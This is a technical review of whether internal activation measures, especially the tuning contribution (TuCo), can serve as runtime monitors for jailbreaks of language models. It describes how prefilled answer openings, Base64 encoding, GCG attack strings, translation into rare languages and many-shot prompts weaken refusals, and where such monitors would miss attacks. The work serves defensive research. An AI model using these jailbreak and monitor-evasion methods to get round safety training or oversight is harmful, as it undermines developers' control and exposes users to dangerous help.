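# Internal signals of weakened safety training as runtime monitors for language models

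## Post-training, jailbreaks and what a monitor can read

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. The result is called the base model. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions, answer like an assistant and refuse requests for dangerous help. The refusals sometimes fail, so companies also run monitors, programs that check a model's exchanges while it is in use and flag those that look harmful. A monitor can read the text and also the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while producing an answer. One hope is that a monitor could use activations to detect, before the user sees anything harmful, that post-training is shaping a response less than usual.

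*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. Llama 2 7B Chat, a post-trained model that Meta released in 2023, answers with a refusal that begins "I cannot fulfill your request". On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the base version, which has had no training to refuse, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the chat version never did. Qi and colleagues then attacked the chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma by writing the first few words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. As they supplied more words, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

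A jailbreak changes a chat model's input but not its weights, so the model still contains everything that post-training put into it. If safety training has less influence on the harmful continuation than on the refusal, that difference must arise in the computation for that particular input. The questions for a monitor are whether the difference is detectable in the activations and, if so, whether it can be detected reliably enough to serve as a warning.

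A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give help that its safety training should make it refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a mild example, the question of which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 refused the plain question but answered when the prompt also told it to start its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". Claude v1.3 refused the question in English but answered when it was encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Wei and colleagues think the encoding works because pre-training covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so the model can follow a Base64 request but hasn't learned to refuse one.

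Newer models resist jailbreaks better, though unevenly. *Olmo 3* (Team Olmo, 2025) reports safety scores for Olmo 3 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 73.5 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 25.6 on the harmful part of a set of jailbreak prompts. An updated version scored 89.7 and 71.7. The two sets contain different requests, so the gap between their scores is only a rough measure of the effect of jailbreaking. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) builds on a protocol that pairs a baseline test with an adversarial one, and it treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties of a system.

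### Base models refuse too

Base models refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reports that three small base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) therefore went too far in stating that base models do not refuse such requests. However, it also reports that the internal pattern associated with refusal in chat models already appears in base models, and concludes that safety training puts this pattern to a new use.

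Some of this probably comes from the training data. Recent pre-training data often includes synthetic or safety-filtered text, and may include the output of earlier chatbots. But one of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT existed, and it also refused about half the time, in a blunter style.

Olmo 3 7B, a smaller and more recent model in the Olmo family, shows the same thing. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), its base version refused 56.3% of 200 unsafe prompts and gave harmful replies to 27.3%. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used different prompts and a different automated judge, and measured unsafe rates of 39.0% for the base version and 3.9% for the fully post-trained Instruct version.

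This matters for monitoring post-training's influence. If a jailbreak pushed a model all the way back to its base behaviour, Llama 2 would give harmful answers about two times in three, while Olmo 3 7B would do so between a quarter and two fifths of the time and would often refuse. Base behaviour also depends on how the reply begins. When Wang and colleagues made the Olmo base model start its reply with "Okay" and a comma, 42.4% of its replies to unsafe prompts were harmful, but only 0.2% were when they put a full stop and a paragraph break before the same word.

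### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, which is often used in these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*:

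x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l), l)

Here x(l) stands for the vectors that enter layer l, one per token, and f(x(l), l) for what layer l computes from them. That computation has two parts: attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network that works on each token separately. Applying the rule through all L layers gives

x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0), 0) + f(x(1), 1) + … + f(x(L−1), L−1)

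so the final vector for a token is its starting vector plus one contribution from every layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. From the final vector of the last token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

The sum makes it possible to compare the post-trained model with the base model. Post-training normally keeps the number of layers and the length of the vectors and changes only the function f. One can therefore feed the same x(l) to both versions of layer l and subtract one output from the other. The difference is what post-training changed at that layer for that input.

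It also matters when the monitor reads the activations. The model can process the whole prompt in a single pass, and the activations at the last prompt token determine the first token of the answer. The model then generates one token at a time, adding each to the input before computing the next. A monitor that reads the prompt's activations can act before any answer exists. One that reads activations during generation has more information, but if the service streams its output, the user may already be reading the answer when the monitor acts.

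Activations read at the end of the prompt can give a different result from those read during the answer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured how strongly the activations of Llama 3.1 8B pointed in a direction associated with harmful content. For successful jailbreaks that hid the request inside computer code, the activations at the end of the prompt closely resembled those for harmless prompts. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, they moved away from those for harmless prompts, but the signal stayed weaker than for openly harmful requests.

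Post-training's effect also varies over the course of an answer. Qi and colleagues gave base and chat models the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token. The models differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence between the two models' predictions starts at about 1.8 and falls to about 0.5. These differences are in the models' outputs, and differences in their activations may not follow the same pattern exactly. Still, the results suggest that a small gap between the two models late in an answer is normal.

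### What a monitor can read

The prompt is the first thing a monitor can read. A classifier that reads it as text can block a request before the model runs, but it has to detect harmful requests however the attacker disguises them, and it cannot determine whether the model would have refused anyway.

Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue for probes mainly on the grounds that the model already computes its activations, so the only extra computation is running the probe itself. Their probes screen prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattack requests.

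A monitor can instead evaluate the model's response once it is written. An output classifier reads only the text the user would receive, while an exchange classifier also reads the conversation that led to it. Both need a separate model, which may take as much compute to run as the one being monitored. Some developers therefore build cascades, in which a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and sends only the suspicious cases to one that needs more.

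Another signal is the difference between the base model and the post-trained one. Nuti and colleagues measure it for each prompt with a single number, the tuning contribution (TuCo), which is post-training's share of what the layers add to the residual stream. Unlike a probe, which needs many labelled examples of harm, TuCo needs none. However, it requires access to the base model's weights and running the base model's layers alongside those of the model in use.

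### Ten scored prompts

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide which scores are high enough to act on. The ten prompts below, with invented scores, are enough to define the usual measures. A higher score means more suspicion.

| Prompt | Did the model give harmful help? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary request, opening of the answer supplied | yes | 0.92 |
| Burglary request inside a role-play | yes | 0.81 |
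| First half of a news article, to continue | no | 0.70 |
| Burglary request in Base64 | yes | 0.64 |
| Question in Swahili about the weather | no | 0.41 |
| Request for extremist propaganda, no jailbreak | yes | 0.35 |
| Request for a birthday poem | no | 0.30 |
| Question about stopping a computer program | no | 0.22 |
| Request for a soup recipe | no | 0.15 |
| Plain burglary request, which the model refuses | no | 0.08 |

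The threshold is the score at which the monitor flags a prompt. At 0.60 it flags four prompts, three of them harmful. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags, is 3/4, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags, is 1/6, or about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 50%. Lowering it to 0.33 catches all four harmful prompts but doubles the false alarms to two.

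AUC measures how well a monitor ranks cases, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the harmful case scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Even with an AUC of 0.875, this monitor misses at least one harmful case or flags at least one harmless one at every threshold.

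The last row is labeled "no" because the model refused, even though the request was harmful. Someone who wanted to catch malicious users would label it "yes", which would change every figure above. For TuCo, low values are the suspicious ones, so a monitor would flag values below the threshold instead of above it.

### Weak influence and harmful content

Even if the invented scores perfectly measured how little post-training shaped each response, the monitor would still put three of the 24 pairs in the wrong order. This is because post-training can have little influence on a harmless exchange and considerable influence on a harmful one.

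The news article shows that post-training can have little influence on an output that is still harmless. Models learn to continue ordinary prose in pre-training, and post-training changes this little. Nuti and colleagues found that TuCo was so much lower on excerpts of web text than on chats with an assistant that it separated the two with an AUC of 1.0 in all three Llama models they tested. A base model that refuses is a clearer example, because it has had no post-training. When Qi and colleagues started the Llama 2 base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

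The propaganda request is the opposite case, in which a model causes harm without any sign that its post-training has weakened. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request in its tests, on subjects such as radicalisation, without a jailbreak. Some developers deliberately train models to comply. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* concerns models post-trained to obey every request, harmful or not, so that researchers can measure what a model is capable of. When such a model gives a harmful answer, its post-training is working as intended. Post-training can also make a model less safe by accident. Latif and colleagues tested an Olmo 3 7B model that had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning on general tasks, and found an unsafe rate of 55.7%, compared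 with 39.0% for the base model.

Jailbreaks can exploit post-training. Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to follow rules such as not apologising and never using the word "cannot", then asked the forbidden question. They argue that training to follow instructions made the model obey these rules, which prevented its usual refusals. When they reversed the rules, telling the model to consider apologising, the attack failed on every prompt. If they are right, one part of post-training was helping to defeat another, and there is no obvious reason to expect a measure of post-training's total influence to drop. TuCo is such a measure and does not separate safety training from the rest of post-training. Nuti and colleagues present it as an analysis tool and say they did not design it to detect attacks.

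There is some evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in the activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse it. In a post on the same work, they locate the harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal signal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A monitor that read the harmfulness signal could catch those attacks whether or not post-training's overall influence had fallen.

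The harmfulness signal needs to be interpreted carefully, though. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction from models from 75 separate pre-training runs. In 71 of them, the readings depended mostly on which token the instruction ended with.

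## Tuning contribution: a measure of post-training's share in one response

The tuning contribution (TuCo) is a number between 0 and 1 that Nuti and colleagues compute from the differences between the base and post-trained versions of each layer. Computing it does not require knowing which direction in the activations represents harm or refusal.

### Splitting each layer's output

The measure is based on an idealised picture of post-training. In this picture, a base model consists of circuits, small sub-networks that each read the residual stream and add something to it. Post-training leaves these circuits unchanged and creates some new ones. The difference between a layer's outputs in the base and post-trained models is then exactly what the new circuits added, so their contribution can be measured without finding them.

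The subtraction works whether or not the picture is accurate, so Nuti and colleagues turn it into a definition. With x(l) taken from the post-trained model, they write

PTC(l) = f_base(x(l), l)

FTC(l) = f_post(x(l), l) − f_base(x(l), l)

PTC is the pre-training component and FTC the fine-tuning component, fine-tuning being their word for post-training. By construction the two add up exactly to the post-trained layer's output. The procedure for a prompt is:

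1. Split the prompt into tokens and look up their starting vectors, x(0). Set two running totals, P and F, to zero.
2. Pass x(l) through the base model's layer l. The result is PTC(l).
3. Pass the same x(l) through the post-trained layer and subtract PTC(l). The result is FTC(l).
4. Add the last token's part of PTC(l) to P, and the last token's part of FTC(l) to F.
5. Set x(l+1) = x(l) + PTC(l) + FTC(l), which is what the post-trained model computes anyway, and go on to the next layer.
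6. After the last layer, compute

TuCo = ‖F‖₁ / (‖P‖₁ + ‖F‖₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so the 1-norm of (3, −2) is 5. The procedure takes about as much compute as running the model twice.

The totals cover only the last token because the model computes the next token's probabilities from it, and including every token of a long prompt would dilute the measurement. In a chat, the last token before the answer is usually a template token, one of the formatting tokens between the user's turn and the assistant's. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reviews evidence that much of what chat training adds sits at template tokens, which gives this choice some independent support. Laubrock also swapped internal states between models from different stages of training while they judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. From the middle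 layers on, post-training's effect transferred between models through the states at positions after the text, but not through the states of the text itself. The positions after the text include the question as well as the last token, so this result only partly supports TuCo's choice. The evidence also suggests that TuCo values from prompts with different templates may not be comparable.

### Two small examples

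Suppose a model has two layers and uses vectors of two numbers. Two prompts end in the same token, whose starting vector is (0, 0). The layers' outputs still differ between the prompts because they also depend on the earlier tokens, which are different.

| Prompt and layer | Base layer's output | Post-trained layer's output | Difference | State after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, layer 1 | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
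| Ordinary, layer 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (0, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Weakened, layer 1 | (2.5, 2) | (3, 2) | (0.5, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Weakened, layer 2 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |

For the ordinary prompt, P is (4, 4) and F is (1, 1). Their 1-norms are 8 and 2, so TuCo is 2/(8 + 2) = 0.20. For the weakened prompt, P is (4.5, 5) and F is (0.5, 0), so TuCo is 0.5/(9.5 + 0.5) = 0.05.

Both prompts end in the state (5, 5), so the model assigns the same next-token probabilities after each. TuCo fell by three quarters only because the base layers would have produced more of that state without post-training. A low value therefore means only that post-training made little difference to the layers' outputs.

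In a summary for lay readers, Nuti and colleagues present TuCo as a percentage, as in "30% tuning contribution". Reading it as a share fits their idealised picture, in which post-training adds new circuits, but fits less well when post-training changes old ones. Suppose post-training halves a base circuit's output, from (4, 4) to (2, 2). The difference is (−2, −2), and TuCo is 4/(8 + 4), or 33%, although everything left in the stream came from the base circuit. If post-training strengthened the circuit by a quarter, the difference would be (1, 1) and TuCo would be 20%, the same as for the ordinary prompt above.

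Such cases may be common. Laubrock cites work showing that fine-tuning tends to enhance existing mechanisms more than it creates new ones, and the refusal pattern that Arditi and colleagues found in base models looks like another example. TuCo is best read as a relative size, because its two parts can overlap or oppose each other.

### Cancellation and indirect effects

TuCo adds the differences before taking their size, so differences of opposite sign cancel. Suppose both base layers output (2, 2), and post-training adds (1, 1) at the first layer and (−1, −1) at the second. F is then (0, 0) and TuCo is 0, the same as with no post-training.

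Post-training may still have changed the result. The post-trained model's state was (3, 3) after the first layer and (4, 4) at the end. The base model on its own would have reached (2, 2) after the first layer. From there, its second layer might have output (0, 3) instead of (2, 2), which would give a final state of (2, 5). In that case, post-training changed the final state by changing the input to the second base layer, but TuCo counts all of that layer's output as pre-training's contribution.

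Exact cancellation is unlikely across thousands of numbers. Partial cancellation is more plausible, since some parts of a transformer delete information that earlier layers wrote. The indirect effect does not depend on cancellation, because every base layer after the first receives a state that post-training has already altered. Attention can also bring in changes that post-training made at earlier tokens, and these count towards P if the base layer's attention would have brought them in too.

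Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how much the effect of post-trained layers depends on the state they receive from earlier layers, using five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each prompt, Zhou found the first point where the two models preferred different tokens. Zhou then replaced roughly the last 40% of the base model's layers with the tuned model's and measured how far the tuned model's preferred token gained on the base model's in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. The replacement added 0.759 logits on average when the earlier layers came from the base model, and 2.439, more than three times as much, when they came from the tuned model, with which the late layers had been trained.

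This dependence varies with the kind of post-training. Zhou found almost no dependence on mathematics prompts for a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics. The late layers added 3.430 logits when they received the base model's state and 3.275 when they received the tuned model's.

Nuti and colleagues prove that their split is unique, in the sense that any division of the model into base circuits and added ones gives the same two components at each layer. The proof takes the post-trained model's states as the inputs. TuCo is an exact measurement under this convention, which is reasonable but not the only one. Zhou's results suggest that for instruction-tuned models, feeding both layers the base model's states instead could give components of quite different sizes.

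### What the bound guarantees

The ratio in TuCo comes from a theorem about how far apart the final states of the two models can be when each runs on its own. Let β be the largest value that the ratio of F to P plus F reaches after any layer, with totals taken over all tokens. Let M be the largest 1-norm of any base layer's output. Let B be the base layers' Lipschitz constant, the most their output can change per unit of change in their input. For a model with L layers, Nuti and colleagues prove that

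‖x_post(L) − x_base(L)‖₁ ≤ L · M · (1 + B)^L · β / (1 − β)

The proof starts from the gap between the two models, which is zero at first and grows at each layer for two reasons. Post-training adds its difference, and the base layer's outputs on the two models' states differ by at most B times the gap so far. By the discrete Grönwall inequality, the final gap is at most (1 + B)^L times the largest running total of the post-training differences. By the definition of β, that total is at most β/(1 − β) times the running total of the base outputs, which is at most L · M.

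The theorem as printed takes the maximum only up to the second-to-last layer. The proof includes the last layer, which is necessary because a model that post-training changed only in that layer would otherwise have β = 0 and still end in a different state.

The theorem guarantees that if β is zero, the two models end in the same state. It gives no such guarantee when TuCo is zero, because TuCo uses only the totals after the last layer and only the last token. In the cancellation example, TuCo was 0, but the final states (4, 4) and (2, 5) were a distance of 3 apart. β was 1/3, the ratio after the first layer. With M = 4 and B = 1.5, which fit that example, the theorem's upper bound on the distance is 25.

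The bound is far too loose to use in calculations for a real model. The factor (1 + B)^L grows exponentially with depth, and with B = 1 and 32 layers it is about 4.3 billion. Nuti and colleagues show that B is finite when layers normalise their inputs, as most modern ones do, but a finite B can still be very large. Such bounds generally have this problem. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a residual network grows as a product over its blocks.

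In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers under constraints meant to keep this bound low. When their 145-million-parameter model matched an ordinary one in accuracy, its bound had risen to 10^264. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so in practice the model stayed far from the worst case.

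The theorem is also one-sided, since a large β permits a large gap between the two models' final states but does not imply one. Even a small gap can change which token is most likely, after which the models' answers may diverge completely. The theorem makes it reasonable to compare the sizes of the two components, but it gives no TuCo threshold below which a response is suspicious.

### Why TuCo adds up the layers

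TuCo uses the sum over all layers, although the theorem concerns the maximum β. Nuti and colleagues explain this choice with a four-layer model in which h is any nonzero vector.

| Layer | Pre-training component | Fine-tuning component | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | h | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −h/2 | 1 |
| 3 | h | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | −h/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each component adds h/2 in total, so a sensible measure should give each a share of one half, as TuCo does. The maximum ratio is 1 because the ratio is also computed after the first layer, when pre-training has not yet added anything. Using the maximum as post-training's share would leave pre-training with a share of 0, even though the two components added the same vectors in a different order.

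The maximum also treats the two components unequally. If pre-training's share were also computed as its largest ratio after any layer, it would be 2/3 here, and the two shares would add up to 5/3. Shares computed from the final sums always add up to 1.

The drawback of adding the layers' differences before taking the norm is the cancellation described above. Taking the 1-norm of each layer's difference first and then adding the norms would avoid this, and would give 4/(8 + 4), or 1/3, in the example where TuCo was 0. But it would also count what later layers erased, and would lose the connection with the final state, which equals the starting vector plus P and F.

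### Changing the size of the component

A measure of the fine-tuning component's size is only useful if that size affects what the model does. To test this, Nuti and colleagues multiplied the component by a factor α at every layer:

x(l+1) = x(l) + PTC(x(l), l) + α · FTC(x(l), l)

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary post-trained model, and α = 0 would leave only the base layers. They tried seven values of α between 0.75 and 1.25 on nine open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

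One set of tests covered 23 behaviours, such as political opinions, religious beliefs and personality traits, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each. The researchers chose α on four fifths of the questions and measured its effect on the remaining fifth, rotating until every question had been tested. When they chose α to raise agreement with a behaviour, average agreement rose in all nine models, by about 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Some behaviours changed much more. For example, Llama 2 7B's agreement with statements of Christian belief rose by 30.5 points.

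Agreement fell in all nine models when α was chosen to lower it. In the detailed results, the average fall ranged from 2.3 points for Mistral 7B v0.1 to 13.3 for Vicuna 7B. The paper's main text gives a different range, 2.8 to 25.2.

They also used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and reported statistically significant gains on 71% of the tasks. Llama 2 7B improved by 4.7 points in the humanities, while Gemma 7B and Vicuna 13B stayed within half a point of their original scores in the humanities, the social sciences and the sciences. The best α could be above or below 1, so these gains show that the component's size affects accuracy, not that more post-training is better.

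This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the component and the answers changed. Two other papers report similar evidence. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that replacing a base model's activations with those of its fine-tuned version, along the 16 directions in which the two differed most, recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding such differences to a model's activations can make it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

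However, these two results suggest that size is a crude summary of the difference. If 16 directions carry most of the effect, a prompt could suppress those directions and leave the total size nearly unchanged. In the work on narrow fine-tuning, the characteristic differences appeared even on the first few tokens of random text. Some of what post-training adds may therefore be much the same for every input, and that part would contribute to TuCo without providing information about the prompt.

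The scaling experiment leaves a larger gap on safety. None of the 23 behaviours is refusing a harmful request. In one of the sample answers, Llama 2 7B was given the statement that rudeness is fine if it gets results, and it declined to endorse it at α = 0.75, 1 and 1.25. The range of α was also narrow. In the ordinary example above, if the base layers' outputs stayed the same, scaling by 0.75 or 1.25 would move TuCo from 0.20 to about 0.16 or 0.24, and reaching the weakened prompt's 0.05 would take a factor of about 0.21. In addition, α scales the component evenly across layers, which an input that lowers TuCo may not do. The experiment makes it plausible that a much smaller component would mean weaker refusals, but it did not test that.

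### Comparing only the final states

A simpler approach would be to run both models separately and compare where they end up. Nuti and colleagues call this measure OutputCo:

OutputCo = ‖x_post(L) − x_base(L)‖₁ / (‖x_base(L)‖₁ + ‖x_post(L) − x_base(L)‖₁)

OutputCo includes the indirect effects that TuCo assigns to pre-training. In the cancellation example, the base model ended at (2, 5) and the post-trained model at (4, 4). The difference between these states has a 1-norm of 3 and the base state has a 1-norm of 7, so OutputCo is 3/(7 + 3) = 0.30, while TuCo is 0.

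TuCo can also be positive when OutputCo is 0. For the ordinary prompt, the base model on its own would be at (2, 2) after the first layer. If its second layer then output (3, 3), it would finish at (5, 5), the same as the post-trained model, so OutputCo would be 0 while TuCo would be 0.20. Nuti and colleagues prefer TuCo because of cases like this. Post-training can change the model's internal states without changing the next token, and those states can influence later tokens through attention.

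They compared the two measures on Llama 2 7B with prompts of repeated refusals. Each prompt listed questions beginning "Could you tell me", such as whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, each answered "No". It ended by asking whether it was going to rain that day. The format imitates many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful help. As the number of refusals grew, OutputCo at first fell and TuCo rose.

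OutputCo would fall if both models picked up the pattern and predicted another "No", which is plausible because base models are good at continuing patterns. Nuti and colleagues interpret the rise in TuCo as growing activity in the circuits that post-training created, because refusals should activate them. The test shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions on the same prompts, but the interpretation is less certain because nothing else in the test measures what those circuits were doing. A helpful assistant would normally answer a question about the Eiffel Tower, so post-training might equally have been working against the run of refusals. TuCo would rise in either case, because it measures how much post-training adds, regardless of direction.

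## Whether jailbreaks lower the tuning contribution, and what follows if they do

Nuti and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak on open models and found that all three lowered TuCo. The models were versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Gemma from 2023 and 2024, with at most 13 billion parameters each. The researchers present TuCo as an analysis tool, not a detector, but suggest that later work could build it into defences against attacks. No later paper appears to have tested it as a detector, so the case for using it as one depends on their experiments and on other researchers' findings about how jailbreaks work.

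### Attack strings, translation and many-shot prompts

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is an automated search for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes a model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Nuti and colleagues generated 11 such strings, put them in front of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and measured how well TuCo separated requests with a string from requests without one. The AUC was 1.0 for Llama 2 7B, 0.96 for Vicuna 7B, 0.80 for Llama 2 13B and 0.78 for Vicuna 13B. It was only 0.65 for Zephyr Gemma 7B, whose developers trained it mainly to be helpful. Nuti and colleagues repeatedly write that the strings lowered TuCo, but their table labels the attacked prompts as the class with high TuCo, so the labels are probably reversed.

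The Vicuna results suggest that the drop is not specific to safety training. The paper's main text lists Vicuna among the models with such training, but according to the appendix, Vicuna was post-trained only to follow instructions. Vicuna still refused about 70% of plain harmful requests, perhaps partly because the researchers gave it a system message (a standing instruction at the start of the prompt) telling it to avoid harmful content. A string that made Vicuna ignore this message would weaken its instruction-following, which is also part of the post-training that TuCo measures.

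A simpler attack is to translate a harmful request into a language that is rare in the model's training data, which makes the model more likely to answer. Nuti and colleagues translated the AdvBench requests into Japanese, Hungarian, Swahili and Malayalam. The table gives the probability that a request in each of the other languages has a higher TuCo than one in Swahili or Malayalam.

| Model | English | Japanese | Hungarian |
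|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

In Llama 2 13B, TuCo is higher for languages that are more common on the web. English accounts for 50.5% of web content, Japanese for 4.7%, Hungarian for 0.4%, and Swahili and Malayalam for less than 0.1%. Other models do not follow this pattern. In Gemma 7B, Japanese has the lowest TuCo of the languages tested, and a Japanese request has a higher TuCo than a Swahili or Malayalam one only 12% of the time. These TuCo results only compare languages, so they do not show whether TuCo was lower for the translated requests that the models answered.

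With many-shot prompts, TuCo fell as the number of harmful examples grew in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B. In Llama 3 8B it fell only up to 13 examples, by which point the model was already giving a high percentage of harmful answers. Prompt length probably doesn't explain the drop, since TuCo rose in Llama 2 7B when the examples were refusals. But a long list of harmless examples to imitate might lower TuCo too, because base models already continue patterns well.

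### Attacks that worked

A monitor needs to find the attacks that work, so Nuti and colleagues also tested whether TuCo predicts which attacks succeed. They combined harmless prompts, plain harmful requests, and harmful requests with GCG strings optimised against Llama 2 7B. They sampled eight completions of at most 30 tokens for each prompt, and counted a harmful prompt as a successful jailbreak if at least two were not refusals. The AUC below is the probability that a successful jailbreak has a lower TuCo than a prompt from the rest of the set, which includes all the harmless prompts.

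| Model | Success rate of plain harmful requests | Jailbreak success rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.92% | 7.42% | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.19% | 1.10% | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 29.23% | 85.13% | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.19% | 16.36% | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 13B | 33.08% | 76.01% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.96% | 0.24% | 0.51 |

The attacks almost never worked on Llama 3 8B, so its AUC of 0.51 is weak evidence against TuCo. For the same reason, the AUC of 0.87 for Llama 2 13B is weak evidence for TuCo. An AUC of 0.87 also does not determine how many jailbreaks a monitor would catch at a low false-positive rate.

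The rule for a successful jailbreak is loose, since a prompt counts even if the model refused it six times out of eight. The researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, including "However," and "illegal". They could therefore have mistaken a harmful answer that mentioned the law for a refusal. Nonsense that matched none of the phrases would count as harmful help, and 30 tokens are too few to show whether an answer was useful.

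The published AUC of 0.83 for Llama 2 7B may also reflect whether a prompt contained an attack string, rather than whether the attack succeeded. Nearly all the successes in that model had a string, and TuCo separated prompts with and without strings perfectly. Suppose TuCo scored every prompt without a string higher than every prompt with one, but separated successful attacks from failed ones no better than chance. If failed attacks made up a third of the comparison prompts, the AUC would still be 0.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or 0.83. If they made up nine tenths, it would be only 0.55. Comparing successful attacks only with failed ones would show whether TuCo distinguishes them. The Gemma result is harder to explain this way, because the strings barely changed how often that model gave harmful answers.

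### The argument for a monitor

The argument for using TuCo as a warning can be set out in four premises:

1. The model's refusals come from post-training.
2. A successful jailbreak reduces post-training's share of the computation.
3. Harmless inputs rarely reduce it as much.
4. The reduction shows before the answer starts.

If these claims hold, a low TuCo at the end of the prompt is a sign that the model is about to give harmful help. They don't have to hold in every case, but exceptions lead to missed jailbreaks and false alarms.

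### Refusals from pre-training

The first premise fits older models best. Llama 2's base version gave harmful answers to about two thirds of harmful requests, so most of the chat version's refusals must come from post-training. Developers can now add refusals to pre-training data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset that turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested models pre-trained on data that included regular safety reflections. Before any fine-tuning, attacks from one benchmark succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, 2.92% against a model pre-trained with reflections, and 1.01% against a variant of that model.

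In a model like this, TuCo counts part of the refusal as pre-training's contribution. An attack that disabled only that part could raise TuCo. In the previous section's worked example, the pre-training total was 8 and the post-training total was 2, which gave a TuCo of 0.20. If an attack cut the pre-training total to 6 and left the post-training total at 2, TuCo would rise to 0.25, and a monitor that flags low values would miss the attack.

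Ordinary base models pose a similar problem, because they already contain the refusal pattern that safety training uses. If post-training mostly connects that pattern to harmful requests, a small tuning contribution could have a large effect on behaviour, and its size would be a poor guide to how well the model's refusals work.

### Competing objectives and role-play

Nuti and colleagues interpret their results as support for the idea that jailbreaks exploit competing objectives, in this case those of pre-training and post-training. Drawing on earlier work by Kotha and colleagues, they argue that post-training didn't cover requests in rare languages, so the model relies more on what it learned in pre-training. This would explain why TuCo fell.

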